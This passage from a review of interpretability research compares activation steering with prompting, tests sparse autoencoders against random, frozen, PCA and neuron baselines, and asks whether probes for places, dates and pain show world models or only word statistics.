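Prompting does better again when side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including A-PSR and FLAS, on the same Gemma models, and measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks as well as the concept rating. No method that steers activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on the other measures. Steering does have an advantage when a user tries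 to get around the restriction. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that their trained interventions kept suppressing a concept under jailbreak prompts that overcame an instruction to avoid that concept.

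## Do trained dictionaries beat random features, principal components and single neurons?

Detection and steering test whether an SAE is useful for a particular task. Researchers who design SAEs also score the dictionary itself by how accurately it reconstructs activations and how clear its latents' meanings are. High scores suggest an SAE has found the model's own features, but only if a dictionary that hasn't found them would score lower. To check whether it would, researchers have put random numbers into the model or the SAE, compressed the same activations with PCA, and used the model's neurons in place of latents.

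### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several random versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had new random values for every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used Pythia's weights from before training.

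To measure interpretability, they gave a language model texts on which a latent was active and asked it to describe the pattern. They then highlighted tokens in other texts, some where the latent was active and some where it wasn't, and asked the model to pick out the correct highlights using only the description. They scored its choices by AUC and tested 100 latents from each SAE.

On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. At 70 million parameters, the random network scored worse than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The resulting latents scored close to 0.5.

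A random network can score well because it preserves structure already in its input. If an activation is a sum of sparse features, h = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z. The feature directions change, but the strengths z, and therefore their sparsity, stay the same. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear layers also preserved sparsity, and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues don't settle whether preserved or increased sparsity explains their results.

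The descriptions of these latents may still be correct. A latent in a random network may respond only to the word "cat". Describing it as a cat latent would then predict its activity perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. The score measures whether a latent follows a pattern that can be put into words, not whether the pattern came from training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A latent active on a single token has zero entropy, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has three bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. But entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the meaningless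 control had high entropy throughout.

The similarity may be partly specific to text. Heap and colleagues note that in an earlier study, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. A word is already a sparse, meaningful unit before any network processes it, but no single chess symbol contains a useful concept such as a fork. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores are poor evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that SAEs find only what a random network also contains.

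### A dictionary with known answers

With a real model, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so a perfect SAE would have one latent for each feature.

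When all features were equally common, one SAE design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Three others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, while the other designs let the number vary. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule left less room for alternative solutions.

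In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore didn't show that TopK had recovered far more features.

The low percentages overstate how much of the data the SAEs missed, because the SAEs found mostly common features. Feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature occurrences, the most common 9% for 59%, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learned only common features can therefore describe much of an ordinary activation, but it would be poor at finding rare features, which safety researchers often want to use it for.

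The artificial data may also be harder than real activations in one respect, because they are denser, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model mostly used 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, about a third of that density. However, Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder, because real features are correlated. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated, and TopK was again the best. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs.

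### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which some weights kept their random starting values or stayed close to them:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide when a latent is active stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
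- In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

They tested four properties. They measured reconstruction by explained variance. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a latent and another use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Sparse probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents classify a text, such as by language or topic. To test causal editing, they used RAVEL, which transfers latent strengths from one word to another. For example, moving some of the strengths for "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

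The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
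| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder (the main text gives 0.88 for interpretability), while the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The abstract omits two lower scores, the soft-frozen decoder's 0.66 on probing and the frozen decoder's 0.55 on editing.

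Choosing the best baseline for each test is reasonable if the aim is to show that no single score proves that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But this choice doesn't show that any one partly random SAE is as good as a trained one.

### How random are the baselines?

A frozen decoder is not a random baseline for sparse probing, because probing uses only the latents' strengths, which come from a trained encoder. The decoder directions also contain some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations, so the directions lean toward the leading principal components.

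The frozen encoder is the better test of whether random latents can detect concepts. It scored 0.083 lower than the trained SAE when the test used one latent and 0.118 lower when it used five. It still did much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, presumably because the test uses labels to pick the best of the dictionary's 73,728 latents. Some random directions will separate two classes fairly well by luck.

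The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A unit vector d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction d₀ has the form

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u can be any unit vector at right angles to d₀. The cosine similarity between d and u is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so training can turn a latent from almost no alignment with a feature to substantial alignment. The encoder is also free to learn exactly when the feature is present.

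Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is a good reason to think the soft-frozen latents can't point directly at the model's features. But a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature may be good enough for most of these tests.

A stricter limit supports this reading. Korznikov and colleagues required each latent's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its random start, so its similarity to any direction at right angles to that start could be at most 0.31. Causal editing fell from 0.720 for the fully trained SAE to 0.681, and explained variance fell from 0.852 to 0.691. When the directions stayed fixed at the same kind of random start, the scores were 0.562 and 0.430. Allowing a small movement therefore improved both scores more than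 removing the limit did, which suggests that the learned part of each direction accounts for much of the performance even when it is small.

Korznikov and colleagues instead suspect that SAEs mostly learn to combine nearly random directions efficiently, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. After 5% of the training, one of their ordinary SAEs had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still near their random starting points.

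### Gaps and noise

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with three random seeds for each SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. Some of the 30 comparisons use weak ways of choosing the random weights, so these counts overstate the advantage of trained SAEs. But a test with three seeds can easily miss a modest difference, so the 19 non-significant results for probing and editing are not evidence that the methods are equal.

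The scores come from SAEBench. To measure how much its results vary by chance, Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, May 2026) ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. Two single runs must differ by at least 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For interpretability, the standard deviation was 0.004, so the smallest reliable difference was 0.016.

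| Test | Fully trained minus best frozen version | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Causal editing, combined RAVEL score | −0.008 | 0.004 |

Only the difference in probing with one latent is within the test's noise. With five latents, the trained SAE leads by more than four times the threshold for a reliable difference. The soft-frozen decoder's lead in causal editing is twice the threshold, but both SAEs' scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between seeds, so there is no good evidence that either is better. RAVEL's separate score for whether an edit changes the intended attribute is much noisier, with a threshold of 0.075. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder trail the trained SAE on the combined score by 0.166 and 0.079, both more than either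 threshold.

These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from a different SAE, a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the same layer of the same model. They apply to single runs, while most of Korznikov and colleagues' scores are averages over three seeds. They also leave out the variation from training a new SAE with a different seed.

That variation can be larger than the differences researchers want to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. In probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. At some settings, an SAE's scores on two other tests in the suite, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, fell with more training.

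A near tie on this benchmark could therefore mean that the SAEs are similar or that the test is not sensitive enough to distinguish them. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, with a threshold of 0.004 for one latent. Korznikov and colleagues used an older version with five kinds of task, so repeating their comparison on the larger set would be informative. Their main recommendation holds either way. A new SAE design should be compared with partly frozen versions of itself, and a high score without that comparison is weak evidence of learned features.

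### Where PCA loses

Trained dictionaries have their clearest advantage in reconstruction. PCA is a strong baseline here, because no fixed set of k directions reconstructs centred data with a smaller squared error than the top k principal components. An SAE can do better only because it uses a different set of directions for each activation.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared SAEs with PCA at 64 coefficients per activation. Ordinary PCA used the same 64 components every time, while an adaptive version could use different components for different activations. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary PCA left 0.52 of the variance unexplained, adaptive PCA left 0.43, and the SAE left 0.21. Adaptive selection therefore accounts for less than a third of the SAE's advantage over ordinary PCA. The rest comes from the SAE's dictionary, which has four times as many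 directions as the activation has dimensions and doesn't require them to be at right angles.

We would expect this result if models store many sparse features in superposition. But the artificial data showed that a dictionary can reconstruct well without containing the right features, so the result is much better evidence that SAEs compress well than that they identify a model's concepts.

The comparison leaves out the first principal component, because this one direction can make almost any reconstruction look good. Language models often produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If its share is w₁ and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

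unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w₁) × unexplained share of the rest

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component explains all but about 0.0011 of the variance (1 − w₁), so PCA with a single component would already score about 99.9%. The SAE left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but its usual score would be 99.96%, because 0.33 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0004.

The dominant component also affects which latents an SAE learns. Suppose the component runs along the horizontal axis and an activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with a strength of 10. Two latents along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 can reconstruct it equally well, each with a strength of 7.07, because their vertical parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not their total strength, so if it has latents to spare, its training favours neither solution. SAEs that start from different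 random weights end up with different latents for the same component.

Researchers often rank latents by removing each one and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. When two latents cancel each other out, removing one leaves an error that nothing offsets, so these arbitrary latents appear very important. In five of the models Delisle and Tan tested, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart in another SAE that differed only in its random seed. Among 50 latents picked at random, an average of 19 to 27 had none.

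To fix this, Delisle and Tan combined the two methods. They subtracted the first principal component, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another SAE rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. On Qwen, the reconstruction error outside the first component fell by a third. But only 44–68% of all latents in a dictionary had a counterpart, so many of the less important ones still depend on the random seed.

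### The network's own neurons

Every dictionary so far, including PCA, is added to the model, but a language model also has units of its own. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the layer's input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation. Like an SAE latent, it has weights that determine when it is active and a direction that it adds. Unlike a latent, it is already part of the model's computation, so using it requires no further training and leaves no reconstruction error.

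Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. But earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs may have been biased against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revisited these comparisons for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour.

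Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's influence on this preference, kept the most influential units as the circuit, and replaced all the others with their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that remains. For example, if the gap between the scores for "are" and "is" is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged only the circuit's units to check that the preference disappeared.

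Earlier studies had represented neurons by the output of the MLP block, which sums the vectors of all its neurons, so each coordinate mixes many of them. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, circuits became about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still had a slight advantage, but it disappeared with RelP, a better method of estimating influence. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores in both directions. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

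Much of the SAE's earlier advantage in this test therefore came from a poor choice of baseline. The test sentences follow a few fixed templates, and a small circuit isn't necessarily one that people can understand. To examine this, Arora and colleagues also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of the neurons in a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This shows that some readable neurons affect the answer, but not that the other 234 are readable, because they chose the 23 for their descriptions. They acknowledge that fairly complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

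### How clean are neurons?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues much more broadly that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly. Its main historical example is InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the original problem on architectural flaws and weak tools, and presents the general conclusion as a working hypothesis.

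*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, argues that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Its evidence for sparsity comes from a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, although the test left untouched one block that processes every token.

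The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The Qwen model had needed about 8% of the neurons in the tested blocks, but the Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. This weakens the claim that few neurons matter at a time. It leaves open a separate claim that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately, which inneratom-ai attributes to Cammarata.

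Both measurements are averages over many tokens, and a model could need different neurons in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one original aim of this research was to anticipate novel and unexpected behaviour, so the choice of test prompts matters.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a more limited conclusion about what neurons do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and the apostle John. An automatic description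 of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is compatible with Cammarata's claim but doesn't establish it. A neuron that contributed ten unrelated concepts, one at a time, would fit their result but wouldn't have one main job in Cammarata's sense.

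Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. But Arora and colleagues changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions by rescaling a single neuron. The two findings are easier to reconcile if that neuron controls what kind of answer the model gives, as its place in the "say a capital" group suggests, and knowledge of which city is the capital is spread over many other neurons.

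In practical use, neurons do about as well as the earlier comparisons between methods with and without labels would suggest. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

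## Does decoding places, dates or emotions show a model of the world?

Some researchers use probes to argue that a language model has built an internal picture of the world its training text describes. If a probe can read a city's latitude from the model's activations, they reason, the model must contain something like a map. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A linear probe on the activations can predict the latitude of places that were not in its training data.
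- Statistics about which words occur together could not support such predictions.
- So the model contains a map, and not just a large collection of word associations.

The evidence for the claim about probes is good. The claim about word statistics looks much weaker because in 2026 a researcher ran the same regression on simple word vectors and got more than half of the original score.

### A map in Llama 2

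Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map from Llama 2. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world with their coordinates, 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, and four smaller sets of places and dated works. They ran each name through the model, stored the activation at its last token, and fitted a ridge regression to the coordinates or dates. Their main measure on held-out names was

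R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that predicts the average for every item scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

| R² on held-out names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
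| Historical figures, year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the world and not only superficial statistics. They called these representations basic ingredients of a world model, but did not claim that Llama 2 has a full causal one. They knew of earlier studies that found geographic information in word embeddings, but those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

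They saw another way a probe could get a high score. Suppose a model has one direction for places in Norway and another for places in Kenya. A probe that gives the Norway direction a weight of 62 and the Kenya direction a weight of 0 would predict a sensible latitude for every town in both countries. The model would represent only which country a town is in, and the probe would have learned each country's latitude from its training labels.

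To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places predicted to be closer to the target's true position than the target itself was, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in the target's country. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because a hierarchy of memberships, such as continents and regions, could produce the same result.

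### Why control tasks do not test word statistics

The random-label check from the first section measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) applied it to the language model ELMo in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label words by part of speech, and the control task gave each word one random label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

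A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point lead on the real task could therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that this control task does not resemble language, because it always gives "love" the same label, whereas in real text the word can be a noun or a verb.

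*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if that is right, simple word vectors could encode it just as genuinely. In the map experiment, a control task would not distinguish Llama 2 from word vectors. The control gives every name random coordinates, and the test names are new to the probe, so nothing it learned from the training names would help it predict the test coordinates. A probe on either representation would fail the control, and both representations would therefore appear highly selective. Testing the premise about word statistics requires running the real task on a representation that contains only word statistics.

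### The same regression on word vectors

A static word embedding gives each word a single vector, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The vector for "Cambridge" is the same in a sentence about England as in one about Massachusetts. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) took Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, averaged the static vectors of the words in each name, and fitted the same kind of ridge regression with the same training and test split.

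Three widely used embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. These scores come from about 7,000 held-out items in each dataset and exclude the 8% to 15% of places with no word in the embedding's vocabulary. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement of the first version of the study, reports an R² of 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates and birth years, but the current version no longer includes the analysis of cities.

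Word statistics therefore support much of the decoding, but Llama-2-7B's R² on coordinates is still about 0.3 higher than the static vectors'. Reducing Llama's activation vectors to 300 principal components lowered R² by at most 0.02, so their greater length doesn't explain the gap. Averaging Llama's input embeddings over the tokens of a name gave an R² of 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static vectors, so most of the gap must come from the processing in Llama's layers.

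Part of that processing is working out what a name refers to. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns static vectors for the subjects of Wikipedia articles as well as for words. The entity vector for Cambridge in England does not include associations from Cambridge in Massachusetts. The next table covers only the items that have an entity vector. Its correlations measure how well the predictions order places within the same country.

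| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
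| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by R², the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death. However, Pythia's median error on places is only half as large, so the two are not as close in typical accuracy as they are in R². R² uses squared errors, so a few very large ones can offset many small improvements. This would happen if Pythia usually located a name accurately but sometimes mistook it for a different place.

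The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage. They start with the correct identity, which a language model has to infer from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of many of the items. Barenholtz uses them only to show that fixed word associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once the right entity is known.

### Countries or coordinates?

Barenholtz also examined what Llama's extra accuracy consists of. About 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries. A method that predicted each place's position as the average for its true country would therefore have an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, well above Llama's, even though it couldn't distinguish between places in the same country. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death.

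The language models' higher scores therefore come mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within centuries, no representation ordered people with a correlation above 0.14. Word associations also carry information about country and century well, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. Barenholtz found that the vectors for names of eastern places resembled those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue".

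This division does not show whether the model stores a set of labels or an imprecise continuous timeline. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation within it is 100/√12, or about 29 years. The standard deviation for all the historical figures is more than 400 years, so centuries would account for nearly all the variance in death dates however a model represented time. A model with a continuous timeline that was typically wrong by 84 years would also sort people roughly by century and fail to order them within each century.

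The within-country correlations also understate what Llama's activations contain. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that could be linearly predicted from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe, which had been fitted mainly to tell countries apart. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict beyond country reduced the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of Llama's ordering of places within countries therefore cannot be predicted linearly from static word vectors.

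Leaving out whole groups is a better test of a map, because a probe can't learn the position of a country or century missing from its training data. Barenholtz left out each continent in turn, and every representation did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89. This test is hard even for a model with a good map. The Americas contain most of the places at far western longitudes, so a probe trained without them has to extrapolate, and Llama's median longitude error for the Americas was 152.5 degrees.

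Leaving out periods of history separated the language models from the static vectors more clearly. Llama's R² was 0.19 and Pythia's 0.11, while GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors scored −0.11, −0.16 and −0.27. This suggests that the language models have some ordering of time that the static vectors lack, though Llama's score is far below its 0.78 on a random split. A similar comparison for places could leave out single countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, which requires less extrapolation than leaving out a continent.

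### How word counts can produce a map

It may seem surprising that word statistics contain coordinates at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. Static embeddings learn how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the individual words. In the kind of embedding Karkada and colleagues study, the principal components of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of M, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. They then assume that, for words such as months or places, M_ij depends only on the distance between the months or places that i and j name, so January and February are as strongly associated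 as June and July. They find that this assumption describes the association of months and years in real text well.

The four seasons show how this leads to geometry. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 with the opposite season. The matrix M has these eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
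| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant pattern. The next two patterns put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the only input was how strongly each pair is associated.

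With more words, the patterns become waves. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, and faster ones add detail. Months form a circle because December is next to January, whereas historical years form an open curve. For places, the slowest waves vary gradually across the map. Karkada and colleagues find such patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in both word embeddings and a language model.

A linear probe can combine these waves into an approximate coordinate, just as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error of the best probe on r components. For many evenly spaced words, this limit falls roughly as 1/r on a timeline and as 1/√r on a map, so halving the limit on a map takes about four times as many components.

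Karkada and colleagues also deleted all the associations between pairs of months, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, so "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August", and the positions of the months follow from these associations. A model could likewise place two cities correctly relative to each other without having read a text that mentions both.

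This undermines the premise that word statistics could not support the probe and gives a reason to expect Barenholtz's result. It also suggests that word statistics can produce a graded map, not just country labels. The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence that they describe language models is empirical. Language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer.

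### Pain and emotion

The same inference appears in research on whether AI systems have states that resemble feelings. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 sentences, half about painful situations and half serving as controls, on topics such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They took the difference between the two groups' mean activations and removed the main directions of variation among the controls. In 25 open models, the resulting direction separated naturally worded held-out sentences with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00.

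Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged word vectors, which scored 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had found that keywords and other surface features scored at most 0.73, and had concluded that the models were not relying on vocabulary. The word vectors close about half the gap between those features and the language models, which suggests that much of the separation can be achieved using word associations. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models could do this.

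Tagliabue and colleagues also wanted to show that the direction represents pain and not distress in general. Its cosine similarity with a fear direction was 0.12, but they found that this depended heavily on the choice of controls. They computed the pain direction by subtracting the average of a set of sentences that included the fearful ones, and this subtraction itself makes the direction less similar to fear. When they compared both pain and fear with neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58. GloVe shows the same pattern, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.61.

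In an October 2026 revision, Tagliabue and colleagues respond to the objection about word statistics, though they don't cite Barenholtz there. They tested four static embeddings and found a similar AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They accept that static vectors can separate the sentences but argue that the vectors don't reproduce the direction's other properties. In the language models, conversations in which a user mistreats the model score 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than conversations in which the user is suffering. With static vectors, the difference ranges from −0.44 to 0.30.

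The two kinds of conversation differ in content as well as in who is harmed, so Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote insults with as few changes as possible, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". This lowered the score on the pain direction in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult, and removed about half of the score's rise above neutral conversations. Such an edit would barely change an average of the word vectors. This is good evidence that the models represent whom an insult is aimed at, not just the vocabulary of suffering. It doesn't show that a model represents its own pain, because the researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, and the direction may track whichever character speaks next.

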